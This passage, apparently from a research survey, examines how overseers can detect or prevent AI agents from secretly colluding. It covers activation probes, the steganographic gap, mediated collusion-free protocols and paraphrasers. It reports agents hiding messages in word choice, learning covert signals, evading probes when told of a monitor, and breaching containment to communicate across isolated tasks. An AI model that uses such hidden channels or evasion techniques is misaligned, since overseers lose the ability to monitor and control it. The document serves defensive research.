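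Rose and colleagues also gave the blackjack table talk to language models without access to any activations. Claude Sonnet 5, asked to look for anything suspicious, flagged all 20 colluding games and all 20 honest ones. Given examples from the committee task, on which the probes had been trained, it caught 11 of the 20 colluding games. Given examples of card-counting teams that used other codes, it caught all 20. It raised no false alarms with either set of examples. The agents' improvised codes therefore left traces that an informed reader could find, unlike the codes in the theorems. In a provably secure scheme, a program outside the model can do the encoding, and the model's activations might then show only that it knows about the plan.

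### Whether the probes detect collusion or the instruction to collude

In these experiments every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by reusing the 50 committee scenarios and adding agents that received the same secret instruction but refused it.

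The probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method couldn't tell the colluders from the refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe that had refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But each refuser's prompt also contained a note that it had declined, which the probe could have used. When they removed the instruction, the note and the private messages and rescored the same public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61. In repetitions on a code-review task and on two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may have occurred because these inputs were unlike the probe's training data.

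Mohsin and Rahman also let agents with identical prompts decide whether to collude. A probe trained on those decisions can't rely on the instruction, because colluders and refusers both have it. The probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73 even after the researchers removed the instruction, so the activations contain some information about the decision. It was a weak alarm, catching 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

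That is still far more than a reader of the discussion could achieve. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target before the vote, and the best detector Mohsin and Rahman could build from public positions caught 5% of attempts. They scored everything before the vote because afterwards a rule that only looks for votes for the target reaches an AUROC of 0.990, and we can learn nothing about the agents' internal states from that result.

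An overseer who can read an agent's activations can usually read its prompt too, so a probe that detects instructions adds little. Such a probe is more useful when the agent acquired its goal in training. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents to collude without mentioning collusion in any prompt, and their instruction-trained probe ranked those agents above honestly fine-tuned ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). But the alarm threshold did not transfer to these tests, and the probe flagged 21% of the runs with honestly fine-tuned agents and 28% of those with unmodified ones.

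Collusion that nobody asked for is even harder to detect. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on pairs of agents that were reviewing each other's work, but a software bug kept the agents from sending enough of it to be checked. Some approved the work anyway. Rose and colleagues counted collusion in 229 of 480 rounds, only two of which contained any explicit reasoning about it. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. The researchers concede that some of the approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion, which would have left less for a probe to find.

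Real agents may well start colluding without being told to. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can develop hidden signals through repeated interaction without a prior code, even when they are instructed to keep the information confidential and a monitor screens each message.

Colluders can also try to defeat the probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, the probe caught 71% of attempts, down from 87%, and it caught only 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but these agents had only been asked to evade the probe, not trained to. Rose and colleagues warn that colluders could coordinate in ways designed to evade interpretability tools, and a model with deliberately obfuscated circuits might collude without producing any pattern a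 probe can recognise.

Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes the probes as relatively simple to run and light on computing time, but the overseer needs access to every agent's activations. A company that runs all the agents has this access, and so does a provider that serves both rival manufacturers. The broker who carries the freight messages does not, and each manufacturer could probe only its own agent.

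### How much a message helps its intended reader

An overseer without access to agents' activations can still watch what the agents do with the messages they receive. Anwar and colleagues start from the fact that agents hide information in order to use it. Their measure compares the Receiver (the agent the message is meant for) with a Sentinel (a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know any secret code).

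The overseer sets both agents a task to which it knows the answer. Let U(X) be the best average score an agent can reach from the background information X, and U(X, Z) the best it can reach when it also has the message Z. The value of the message to that agent is

I = U(X, Z) − U(X).

The steganographic gap is the value to the Receiver minus the value to the Sentinel:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing the gap by I_rec gives the normalised gap, the fraction of the message's value that only the Receiver can use.

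Suppose the overseer asks both agents to guess which of eight equally likely price caps the sender has chosen. From the background alone, each is right 12.5% of the time. A delivery confirmation raises the Receiver's accuracy to 100%. It also raises the Sentinel's to 25%, because anyone can infer from an early delivery day that the order may be urgent. The message therefore improves the Receiver's accuracy by 87.5 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 12.5. The gap is 75 points, or 0.86 when divided by the Receiver's gain to normalise it.

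The gap would be just as large if the agents scrambled their wordings with shared random numbers, because the overseer knows the cap and can check the Receiver's guesses against it. Anwar and colleagues therefore argue that the measure can detect even perfectly secure schemes, as well as codes that survive paraphrasing.

However, the overseer will find the gap only if it asks the right question. If it asks about the delivery day instead, the confirmation raises both agents' scores from 20% to 100% and the gap is zero. The Sentinel must also be comparable to the Receiver, because a Sentinel that does not know the trade's abbreviations would produce a gap even on an honest message. Finally, the definition uses the best score the Receiver could reach, but the overseer observes only the score it does reach, so a colluding Receiver that recognises the test could pretend not to understand.

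An overseer can sometimes test for collusion using the agents' ordinary work. In the blackjack games, anyone who sees the cards can work out the count, so Rose and colleagues could compare the count with each player's bets. The correlation averaged 0.42 for the partner receiving the signals and was close to zero for everyone else. In single games it ranged from −0.88 to 0.95, so an overseer would need to watch many games before relying on it.

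### When the overseer doesn't know the private information

Measuring the steganographic gap requires knowing the right answer. An overseer often doesn't know it, because the information an agent might leak is private. For example, a personal assistant on someone's phone may read medical records and then send a routine request to an agent in the cloud. An overseer who checks the outgoing requests does not know which record the assistant read before sending each one, and telling the overseer would disclose the record.

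Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, asked what a passive overseer can establish in this position. In their example, a sender reads an incident report and tells a receiver which of 16 routes to use. The report also contains a private yes-or-no fact that is irrelevant to the route. Every message has two versions. An honest sender chooses between them by coin toss, while a leaking sender lets the private fact decide. If the fact is "yes" half the time, both senders produce the same mix of messages for every route. The receiver's actions don't help the overseer tell the senders apart either, because the receiver reacts to each message the same way whoever sent it.

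Even an overseer who knows the exact distribution of messages, not just a sample, can therefore conclude only that the leak is between zero and one bit per message. If one version appeared two thirds of the time, the maximum would be 0.459 bits. Pandey and colleagues prove that knowing the messages match the honest distribution for every task is enough to determine the total leak only if, for each task, the sender either has no private information beyond the task or has only one authorised message to send.

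In another test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, acted as the sender and chose among 16 of its own candidate replies. Anyone who knew the decoding rule could recover the private fact in all 8,192 test rounds. The messages still produced the correct route 98.60% of the time, compared with 98.90% for the honest sender. Monitors that checked for odd structure, spelling patterns or improbable wording did no better than guessing. A monitor given the sender's method of selecting replies reached an AUROC of 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16.

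So this sender was detectable, but only because honest replies already depended slightly on the private fact. Pandey and colleagues prove that, in a balanced case with *k* candidates, selection changes the distribution of messages by

(1 − 2^−k) × (how much honest messages depend on the private fact).

With 16 candidates, the first factor is almost 1. If honest replies are unrelated to the fact, selection changes only which reply goes with which record, and the overall mix of replies stays the same. So an honest agent that is careful with private information makes a dishonest one harder to detect. Pandey and colleagues designed a second sender to preserve the distribution of honest replies. It still revealed the fact in 97.7% of rounds, and the informed monitor's AUROC against it fell to 0.540.

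Prevention was much easier in the same experiment. Pandey and colleagues replaced each message with a standard statement of the route the receiver would have read from it, and none of the receiver's decisions changed. If a private fact is equally likely to be true or false whatever the route, the remaining leak is at most twice the rate of routing errors, which is 0.028 bits here. This limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key.

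### Collusion with no message to block

Replacing sellers' messages would not stop them from colluding if they don't need to communicate. Each seller posts a high price, sees that the others do the same, and learns that undercutting leads to a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. Rose and colleagues cite experiments in which simple learning programs, and later language models, settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Blocking all communication between the sellers would not help either, as Anthropic's pricing game showed.

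*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators audit the prices instead. The paper defines a plausibly non-collusive algorithm, and a regulator tests whether an algorithm meets the definition by running a statistical test on data the algorithm has collected. The test checks whether the seller set prices as a firm pursuing its own profit would under the same conditions.

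The test is based on calibrated regret. For each price the seller used, the auditor takes all the rounds in which the seller posted that price and calculates how much more the seller would have earned in those rounds at the best alternative price, with competitors' prices unchanged. A good independent algorithm learns to choose the more profitable prices, so its average regret shrinks toward zero.

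Suppose a steel seller with costs of 600 euros a tonne charges 1,000 euros and sells a tonne in 30% of rounds. It earns 120 euros a round on average. At 900 euros it would have sold a tonne in 60% of rounds and earned 180, so its regret is 60 euros a round. A seller that kept its price high out of fear of retaliation has the same regret, because the calculation holds competitors' prices fixed. Hartline and colleagues conclude that algorithms that have colluded on prices above the competitive level can't pass the audit, while good algorithms can pass if they collect the right data. But failing the audit doesn't prove collusion, since an incompetent algorithm also misses profitable prices.

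Judging each price separately lets a seller use private information about demand without being suspected of collusion. It is also a stricter test than comparing the seller's total profit with what one fixed price would have earned over the whole period. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) gives an example to show that the stricter test is needed to exclude more of the algorithms that promote collusion.

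To work out what would have happened at 900 euros, the auditor needs a record of prices and sales that includes rounds in which the seller charged 900, along with the probability of the seller charging that price in each round. The original method therefore required algorithms to give every possible price some chance in every round and to record those probabilities. If a seller tries 900 euros in 1% of rounds, 1,000 rounds provide about ten observations, and the estimated chance of a sale has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The error falls to about 1.5 points after 100,000 rounds, but by then customers may have been overpaying for a long time.

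Sellers also lose money by trying bad prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* relaxes the requirement to try them all. Its test uses the highest regret compatible with the recorded data. The seller must still record its price probabilities, and how to avoid this is an open problem.

The regulator's knowledge of costs also matters. If the steel seller's costs were 800 euros instead of 600, it would earn 60 euros a round at either price and have no regret. A regulator who can't rule out costs of 800 can't call the price of 1,000 suspicious. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* likewise concludes from its experiments that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect prices above the competitive level.

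The audits are for sellers, but the same reasoning could apply to the two purchasing agents. An auditor would ask whether each agent would have gained by bidding more for steel it failed to get. If a shared price cap made them lose orders they could have used profitably, the loss would count as regret even if they never exchanged a message.

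## Protocols that leave no room for hidden messages

An overseer who can't tell whether agents are hiding messages can still change the rules under which they communicate. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) proved that, for a broad class of games, hidden communication between the players is impossible to detect but possible to prevent. A game in this sense is any task in which several parties take turns to act and receive information, such as playing poker or booking a shared truck.

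Their work grew out of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their private inputs. The two rival manufacturers could use it to find a delivery day that suits both without disclosing their production schedules. Such protocols guarantee honest parties privacy and a correct result even if all the others collude. But they don't stop the others from colluding, and may even help them, because encryption needs random numbers to be secure and a sender can hide information in any number that is supposed to be random.

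*Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) applies this point to the US Federal Communications Commission's radio spectrum auctions. The commission has rules against collusion, but bidders have found clever ways to signal to each other. A cryptographic protocol would keep bids secret from the auctioneer's staff, but its random numbers could give bidders a new way to send hidden messages.

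### Players who can speak only to a trusted party

To define collusion-freeness, Lepinski and colleagues imagine each player locked in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, with a single line to a trusted party. On each turn, a player sends the trusted party an action or a signal to abort the game. The trusted party works out the consequences and tells each player only what the rules allow that player to know. Real players have no trusted party, so they run a protocol among themselves. The protocol is collusion-free if dishonest players who use it can achieve together only what they could have achieved in the cages.

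The formal definition covers every group of dishonest players except the full set of players, and every set of efficient strategies they might follow in the protocol. In each case, the same players, placed in cages, must have strategies that lead to computationally indistinguishable results. Ordinary definitions of secure computation let one program control all the dishonest players at once, so they assume the coordination that a collusion-free protocol should prevent.

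Players may compare notes after the game ends and they leave their cages. The definition therefore also requires that colluders who pool everything they saw in the protocol learn no more about the honest players than they could have by pooling what they saw in the cages.

Caged players can still agree on a plan beforehand and signal through their actions, but such signals may be of little use, as a card game that Lepinski and colleagues use in their proofs shows. The dealer privately hands player 1 three cards, each red or black with equal probability. Player 1 publicly guesses the colour of the first card, player 2 the second and player 3 the third, and the dealer then announces who was right.

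If players 1 and 2 could communicate secretly, both would guess correctly every time. In the cages, player 2 learns only player 1's public guess. If that guess is always correct, it contains no information about the second card, and player 2 is right only half the time. Player 1 could instead announce the colour of the second card, but would then be right only half the time. Either way the pair averages 1.5 correct guesses, and no other plan does better. A collusion-free protocol for this game must keep their average to at most 1.5.

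### Fixing the randomness before play

The protocol of Lepinski and colleagues has two phases. In the first, the players generate all the random numbers and secret keys they will need. Colluders can hide messages in this phase, but nobody has yet received a card or chosen an action, so they can only tell each other what they could have discussed before the game.

In the second phase, the players play the game. A player's action and the numbers from the first phase determine every message that player sends. An agent that chooses Tuesday has only one valid string of bits to send. The other players can't predict that string, because they don't know the sender's secret numbers, but they can verify that it is the only valid one. Lepinski and colleagues call this property verifiable uniqueness. If a player sends anything else, the honest players abort.

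The sender attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each message, which convinces the others that the sender computed the message correctly and reveals nothing more. Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs need fresh random numbers, which the sender could use to hide a message. The protocol therefore uses a type that allows only one acceptable proof of each statement. The sender produces this proof with a secret key from the first phase.

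If an accomplice knows the sender's key, the proof is no longer zero-knowledge to them, and they may be able to extract private information from it while everyone else sees a routine message. Colluders could arrange this by agreeing on their keys before the protocol starts.

Lepinski and colleagues use sealed paper envelopes to stop colluders. At the end of the first phase, each player puts a contribution to every other player's secrets into an envelope, and all the envelopes must be on the table before anyone opens one. At least one honest player contributes an unpredictable string, so a colluder's final key depends on something the accomplice could not have predicted.

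From then on, a colluder can leak the key only through actions in the game. In a game of 20 moves with five options each, those actions can carry at most about 46 bits. This limit does not depend on the length of the key, so with long enough keys and suitable cryptographic tools, the leaked bits are provably useless to the accomplice.

### Which games have a collusion-free protocol

Lepinski and colleagues prove four theorems about which games and channels permit a collusion-free protocol. A finite game has a fixed number of players and turns, and finitely many options at each turn. Its actions are public if everyone immediately learns what each player did, though players may still hold secret cards. "No" in the table means at least one game of that type has no collusion-free protocol.

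| Type of game | Channels | Does every such game have a collusion-free protocol? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite, public actions | Broadcast and envelopes | Yes, if trapdoor permutations exist |
| Finite, public actions | Broadcast only | No |
| No fixed end, public actions | Broadcast and envelopes | No |
| Finite, private actions | Broadcast and envelopes | No |

Trapdoor permutations are one-way functions that rearrange their inputs and are easy to invert for anyone who knows a certain secret. Assuming that they exist is stronger than assuming that one-way functions exist.

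The card game shows why broadcast alone is not enough. Before play, players 1 and 2 can agree on one program to control them both and on all its random numbers. Each then runs a copy. If all messages are public, both copies receive the same messages and stay in the same state. Player 2's copy also has player 1's keys, so it can work out player 1's cards from the encrypted traffic, and both players guess correctly every time. An envelope prevents this by giving player 1 something that player 2's copy lacks.

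If the game has no fixed end, the envelopes eventually stop helping. Player 1 can use one guess per round to reveal one bit of what the envelopes contained. If the envelopes contained 10,000 bits, player 2 has them all after 10,000 rounds, and the two can again act as a single player. Using new envelopes during play doesn't solve the problem, because colluders can hide information about earlier rounds in them.

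Two manufacturers that share freight indefinitely are playing a game with no fixed end. They could divide it into monthly contracts, each a finite game with a new first phase. Colluding agents could then use each new first phase to discuss the previous month, which is harmless only if that month's information has lost its value.

In 1985, Claude Crépeau asked whether a cryptographic version of poker could eliminate the advantage players gain by colluding. The first theorem implies that it can, because poker is finite and its actions are public. Players bet, call and fold openly, and they announce which of the five positions in their hand they want to replace, choosing one of 32 possible subsets.

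Lepinski and colleagues also consider a variant in which the other players learn only how many cards a player replaces. This variant has no collusion-free protocol, even though it reveals less. A player who replaces one card can choose any of five, and in the cages an accomplice would learn only that one card was replaced. In a real protocol, the player's messages must depend on which card it was, or the game could not continue correctly. The accomplice receives those messages but can't decrypt them. If the two have agreed on a rule that assigns a bit to every possible message, the player can use the choice of card to convey a bit that the cages would have blocked.

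A designer can repair such a game by giving the player a random code word for each possible private action and having the player publicly announce the code word for the chosen action. This leaves more room for signals within the game, but Lepinski and colleagues expect that colluders would generally have much less power in the repaired game than in a traditional secure protocol for the original.

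### Sending everything through a mediator

Envelopes work poorly when participants are not in the same room because, as Alwen and colleagues pointed out in 2008, engineers would have to control how the envelopes travel, when they arrive, their markings and even their temperature. Software cannot replace them exactly, because an envelope perfectly hides its contents and perfectly prevents them from being changed, and no digital scheme does both perfectly.

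An alternative is to give the parties no direct connection and have them communicate only through a mediator, which re-randomises their messages on the way. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2009) compares this with an auction held by Maccabi, a large Israeli health fund. The fund seated the insurance companies' bidders in separate rooms, searched them for phones and sent an auctioneer from room to room with the results of each round, a job that a server could have done.

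The 2008 paper constructed protocols for two basic tasks between two parties. The 2009 paper extended the method to any number of parties and any function that they can compute efficiently from their private inputs. Its main tool is a commitment, which fixes a value but keeps it hidden until the person who made the commitment chooses to reveal it.

Suppose the two manufacturers want to compute the earliest delivery day that suits them both. The protocol starts from an ordinary secure protocol for this task and proceeds as follows:

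1. Each agent commits to its private input, here the days on which it can accept steel. The agent and the mediator also toss coins together to produce the agent's random numbers, which the mediator receives only as a commitment.
2. When an agent's turn comes, it and the mediator jointly compute the message that the ordinary protocol prescribes, using the committed input, the committed random numbers and all earlier messages. Only the mediator receives the result.
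3. The mediator makes a fresh commitment to that message for each of the other agents, using new random numbers of its own each time, and sends them only these commitments.
4. After the last round, each agent and the mediator jointly compute the delivery day, which the agent receives.

An agent therefore never sees another agent's protocol messages, or even its own. It receives only commitments, and no efficient program can tell a commitment to one message from a commitment to another. A colluder can influence its accomplice only through the final result, and it could have had the same influence in isolation by giving the trusted party a different input.

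The mediator sees the messages of the ordinary protocol, but that protocol keeps inputs secret even from its own participants. The mediator therefore learns nothing about either company's production schedule beyond what the result reveals.

### The one bit that remains

An agent can always refuse to continue, and its refusal can be a signal. In the 2008 version, the other agents learned in which round somebody had aborted, so a colluder with 1,000 rounds to choose from could convey about 10 bits. Alwen and colleagues thought this leak was unavoidable, but in 2009 they reduced it to a single bit.

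The basic idea is to replace a missing or invalid message with a default value and carry on. But each agent signs its messages to stop a dishonest mediator from altering them, so even an honest mediator can't sign a default message for an agent that has quit. The protocol therefore lets the mediator commit to an unsigned dummy message. After the first dummy, every joint computation returns nothing, and the mediator fills the remaining rounds with dummies.

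The other agents can't distinguish these from real messages inside their commitments, so they learn that somebody aborted only at the end, when they receive no result. Even then, they can't tell who aborted, how many did, or when. A colluder also has to decide before learning the result whether to abort, so the bit can't depend on the result.

The bits add up over many runs, but each signal makes a run fail, and the mediator can identify the agent that caused the failure. If the mediator excludes agents that abort more than 1% of their runs, a run can convey at most about 0.08 bits on average, or about 8 bits in 100 runs.

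### Removing randomness or adding it

Verifiable uniqueness removes the sender's choice, while the mediator adds so much randomness that the choice no longer matters. In the example of the eight wordings for a Tuesday delivery, the first approach requires one standard wording, and the second has the carrier pick one of the eight at random before delivering the message. Either way, the receiver learns nothing about the sender's choice. A paraphraser, a model that rewords each message, attempts the second approach for ordinary prose, but without proof that the new wording is independent of the old.

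Unlike Hopper and colleagues' all-powerful warden, the mediator can add randomness without destroying the content. It changes only the random part of a commitment and leaves the message inside unchanged.

The two approaches rely on different honest parties. Verifiable uniqueness needs at least one honest player watching the game, because colluders won't abort it when they break the rules themselves. If the two purchasing agents are the only players and both are colluding, a compliance officer's program would have to join as a third player.

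An honest mediator can stop hidden messages even if every agent is dishonest. Alwen and colleagues chose their 2009 definition so that it would still be meaningful in that case. The mediated protocol also avoids the problem with private actions, because an accomplice never receives the messages that depend on them. For AI agents that already communicate through a server, I think the mediator is clearly the more practical of the two.

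### Why the overseer must control the channel

Neither method works when parties send each other messages over ordinary connections. In that setting, if one-way functions exist, no protocol whose messages have any entropy can be collusion-free. Alwen and colleagues credit this result to Hopper and colleagues.

If a protocol ever lets an agent send more than one valid message, colluders can use Hopper and colleagues' scheme to hide a message in the choice, and the honest participants have no reason to abort. Caged players could not have exchanged that hidden message, so the protocol isn't collusion-free. A designer could prevent this by giving the messages no entropy, but would then lose secure encryption and therefore the privacy of the inputs.

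An overseer that can only read messages and stop the conversation when one breaks the rules can stop only the collusion it detects, so the assumption that defeats detection also defeats prevention. Prevention becomes easier than detection once the overseer controls the channel, either by re-randomising messages in transit or by physically restricting how the players exchange secrets before play.

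The known constructions also require strong cryptography. The mediator's protocols rely on trapdoor permutations, which can exist only if one-way functions do.

*Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) identifies three properties a channel needs to support such protocols for every reasonable task. It must isolate the parties, allowing dishonest ones no more communication than the task itself does. It must generate its own random numbers and use them in what it delivers. And it must be programmable for the task at hand, in a way that changes its behaviour. Ordinary networks and public broadcast channels fail these conditions. A mediator is one of the simplest digital designs that meet all three.

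### What this would cost for language agents

A mediator that works for the colluders can pass messages between them freely. But it can't read honest parties' inputs or falsify their results, because the protocol still provides the usual guarantees of secure computation when the mediator is dishonest. This removes much of the worry about a broker who could change a price while rewording a delivery confirmation. The manufacturers would have to trust the broker to prevent collusion, but they wouldn't have to trust it with their secrets or the terms of their deals.

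A mediator that loses money when the agents collude is therefore a sensible choice. Alwen and colleagues give the example of a spectrum regulator, which has a natural interest in preventing bidders from colluding. In the freight case, the steel supplier has a similar interest because a secret price cap would reduce its revenue. A broker paid by both buyers has less reason to be strict.

The agents must also know each other's public keys before the protocol starts. They communicate only through the mediator, so without the keys, a dishonest mediator could split them into groups, run a separate computation with each group and imitate the missing members. Either an outside authority distributes the keys, or the agents assume that the mediator behaves honestly during the set-up. If an outside authority distributes them, dishonest agents can still choose public keys that contain some information,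 but they must do so before they receive their inputs, so they can't leak the inputs this way.

**Computation.** The theorems guarantee only that the protocols run in polynomial time. Each joint computation in the 2009 protocol opens the commitments to all earlier messages and checks the agents' signatures on them. That takes 4,950 openings in total for 100 messages from agents, and 19,900 for 200. For each message, the mediator must also prove to every agent that they all received commitments to the same value. This may be acceptable for a contract that the agents settle once a week, but it would heavily burden agents that exchange short messages all day.

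In 2008, Alwen and colleagues thought an internet router of the time could do the work of their mediator, since many routers already performed similar cryptographic operations on the traffic they relayed. Their estimate covered only the two basic tasks, not arbitrary functions.

**Generality.** I think the most serious limitation is that someone must first define the game. The protocols block any communication the game doesn't permit, but they deliver everything it does. If the permitted action is to name one of five weekdays, a freight message can convey at most 2.3 bits. If the action is to send any of 40 possible texts, the limit is 5.3 bits, and the code in the eight wordings still works. If agents may send any paragraph of English, a collusion-free protocol delivers the paragraph along with anything hidden in it. Nor do the protocols stop bidders from signaling through the bids themselves.

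To use these protocols, an operator therefore has to reduce the agents' interaction to a list of actions, which amounts to giving them a fixed message format. In Lepinski and colleagues' model, each player is already split into a person who chooses actions and a program that turns them into protocol messages. A language model can take the person's place. It would choose an action such as "Tuesday" from a menu, and the program would do the cryptography and write all the messages.

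Lepinski and colleagues also mention a simpler design, in which everyone commits to a complete strategy in advance and a secure computation then plays out the game. Messages hidden in that computation are useless, because the strategies are already fixed. They reject this design for human players because writing out a complete poker strategy would take more symbols than there are elementary particles in the universe, and people may be unable to describe how they play.

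This objection is much weaker for AI agents, because a model's weights and instructions completely describe how the agent chooses. Two companies could commit to their agents and run both in a secure computation. Running a large model this way would take far more computing time than running it normally, and the agents could still signal through their actions in the game, but their owners could not send them new instructions once play began.

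### Channels outside the protocol

All these guarantees assume that the players have no other means of communicating. Lepinski and colleagues acknowledge that colluders could still signal by winking, coughing or timing their messages, and that closing such channels won't be easy. They consider it progress that cheats would need external means, since previously they could collude through the protocol itself.

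Agents on the same computer can pass information without hiding it in messages. They share processors and memory, and what one program does can affect how fast another runs. *When AI Finds a Way Through the Walls* (Pinheiro, 2026) recounts how Butler Lampson described this problem in 1973. He observed that a program could leak secrets by varying its workload, or even the amount on the bill for its services. He recognised that closing every such channel could be prohibitively expensive, and that limiting how much information they can carry might be more practical. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that agents the company had used to test its containment had found, among other things, communication across isolated tasks.

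Agents can also coordinate through timing inside the protocol, because knowing which round they are in gives them a shared clock. Alwen and colleagues therefore designed their 2012 protocol so that agents never know how far it has progressed and share only the timing of the final results.

The same paper shows that a collusion-free protocol can make a small outside channel larger. Suppose a mediator stores a 256-bit message from agent 1, gives that agent a random 128-bit number as a receipt, and hands the message to agent 2 only if agent 2 presents the same number. Without an outside channel, agent 2 has to guess the number and succeeds with probability 2^−128, so adding this service leaves a collusion-free protocol collusion-free. But agents with a 128-bit outside channel can use it to send the number, and agent 2 then receives all 256 bits.

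Alwen and colleagues call a protocol collusion-preserving if agents who can already exchange some number of bits by outside means gain no further communication from it, beyond what the task itself allows. Under a standard assumption from public-key cryptography, they construct such protocols for a large class of tasks, using a mediator programmed for each task and a registry of public keys. An operator who has limited a hardware channel to 10 bits an hour, but can't close it, could then run the protocol without letting colluding agents exchange any more hidden bits than that.

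## Rewriting messages so that hidden ones are lost

The mediator's protocols need a list of permitted actions, which agents that write to each other in ordinary prose don't have. An overseer can instead pass every message through a paraphraser. If the paraphraser's choice of words doesn't depend on the sender's, it removes anything the sender hid in its wording, whatever code the sender used.

### What an ideal paraphraser leaves

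Motwani and colleagues treat the writing of a message as two steps. The agent first picks a meaning φ that suits its situation and then picks a wording σ for that meaning. An ideal paraphraser works out φ from σ, discards σ, and draws a fresh wording σ′ for the same meaning with its own random numbers:

wording σ → meaning φ → fresh wording σ′

The receiver gets only σ′. If the sender wants to convey a hidden message M, M can influence σ′ only through φ, because the paraphraser's random numbers have nothing to do with M. Rewording φ can't add information about M, so

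I(M; σ′) ≤ I(M; φ) ≤ H(φ).

Here I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. H(φ) is the entropy of the meaning, which measures how much freedom the sender had in choosing what to say. The information that survives an ideal paraphraser is therefore at most H(φ).

Suppose one freight agent recommends a haulier to the other. Three hauliers are equally good, and the message has six places where any of four synonyms would do. The sender's choices can then carry

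- 6 × log₂ 4 = 12 bits in the six words, and
- log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in the recommendation.

The paraphraser redraws all six words, which erases the 12 bits they carried. Those bits could have signalled four price caps, each chosen from eight. The paraphraser still has to deliver the recommendation, so the 1.58 bits carried by the choice of haulier survive. Two messages allow nine combinations of hauliers, enough to signal one price cap. The paraphraser has therefore slowed the colluders from four caps per message to one cap every two messages.

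Motwani and colleagues state the bound for the mix of meanings the model would normally produce. If honest agents recommended one haulier 90% of the time and the other two 5% each, the entropy would be 0.57 bits. Colluders could still send 1.58 bits by recommending all three equally often, but an overseer that counted recommendations would soon notice. Together, a paraphraser and a frequency count therefore limit colluders to about 0.57 bits per message in the long run.

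Colluders will usually fall short of even this limit. Motwani and colleagues point out that a text doesn't always have one clear meaning. For example, "she has wings" could describe a bird or be a metaphor. Practical methods of hiding messages also waste some of the available entropy.

### The cost of erasing twelve bits

Paraphrasing a message takes one model call, which is about as much work as writing the message. The paraphraser needs no key and no sample of honest traffic. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, calculated that using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4 would have added 5% to the price of generating text in October 2023. The delay would have been a bigger problem, because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4 and users would have waited 50% longer.

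Detecting the same 12 bits is far harder. If the colluders choose their synonyms with a pseudorandom function, no efficient reader can do noticeably better than guessing, and no reader at all can if they use fresh shared random numbers.

The bound on how much hidden information survives rewriting needs no cryptographic assumption and holds even for colluders with unlimited computing power. Prevention is therefore much easier than detection when a message is hidden only in the wording. Neither works against the 1.58 bits carried by the recommendation itself, because the paraphraser must preserve the recommendation and a reader sees each haulier recommended a third of the time, as in honest traffic.

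All of this depends on the paraphraser being ideal, which nobody has proved of a real one.

### The impossibility of strong watermarks

Researchers who study watermarks have asked whether an attacker without the key can remove a developer's watermark by rewriting the text. The attacker is in the same position as an overseer who wants to erase a hidden message.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two abilities:

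- **Judging quality.** The attacker can compute a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1 for how well a text y answers a prompt x.
- **Making small changes.** The attacker can alter a text at random, and each change has at least some fixed probability ε of not lowering the score. A long enough series of changes must be able to lead from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one, and the changes must not follow a regular cycle.

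In the proof, the attacker keeps each change that leaves the text at least as good as the original and discards the rest. After enough steps, the text is a nearly random draw from all the good answers, whatever the starting text was. The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time, *t*. The watermark's key affected only the starting text, so the developer's detector flags the result no more often than it flags unmarked text. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

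If the detector wrongly flags a fraction α of unmarked texts, the attacker succeeds with probability of about (1 − α)/2 after a number of attempted changes proportional to *t*/ε. When α is 10%, that probability is 45%. It is halved because the assumptions in this version of the theorem cover only answers of at least median quality. If they hold for nearly all answers, the probability approaches 90% with the same α.

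If an overseer could run the same walk on agents' messages, the final text would contain no information about the original except roughly how good it was. The walk would therefore remove hidden messages as well as watermarks, including a message hidden in the choice of haulier.

However, the walk preserves quality but not meaning. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone removing a watermark from an essay only needs another essay that would get the same grade. Freight agents also need the delivery day to stay correct. The overseer could include the correct day in the quality score, but it would then have to know that day, in which case it could have written the confirmation itself.

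Alternatively, the overseer could accept only changes that preserve the original message's meaning. If the walk still mixes, it ends at a random wording of that meaning, which is what an ideal paraphraser produces. Overseers could then remove messages hidden in the wording, just as attackers can remove watermarks under the theorem, but agents could still hide messages in what they choose to say.

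### Whether the assumptions hold

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on news articles that the language model Llama 2 7B had continued for about 200 tokens (word fragments). A smaller model, T5, replaced short stretches of the text, and other models checked the quality. When the researchers had T5 write the continuations itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama 2's version in all 40 cases. An overseer may therefore be able to use a much weaker model to remove hidden messages from a strong model's text.

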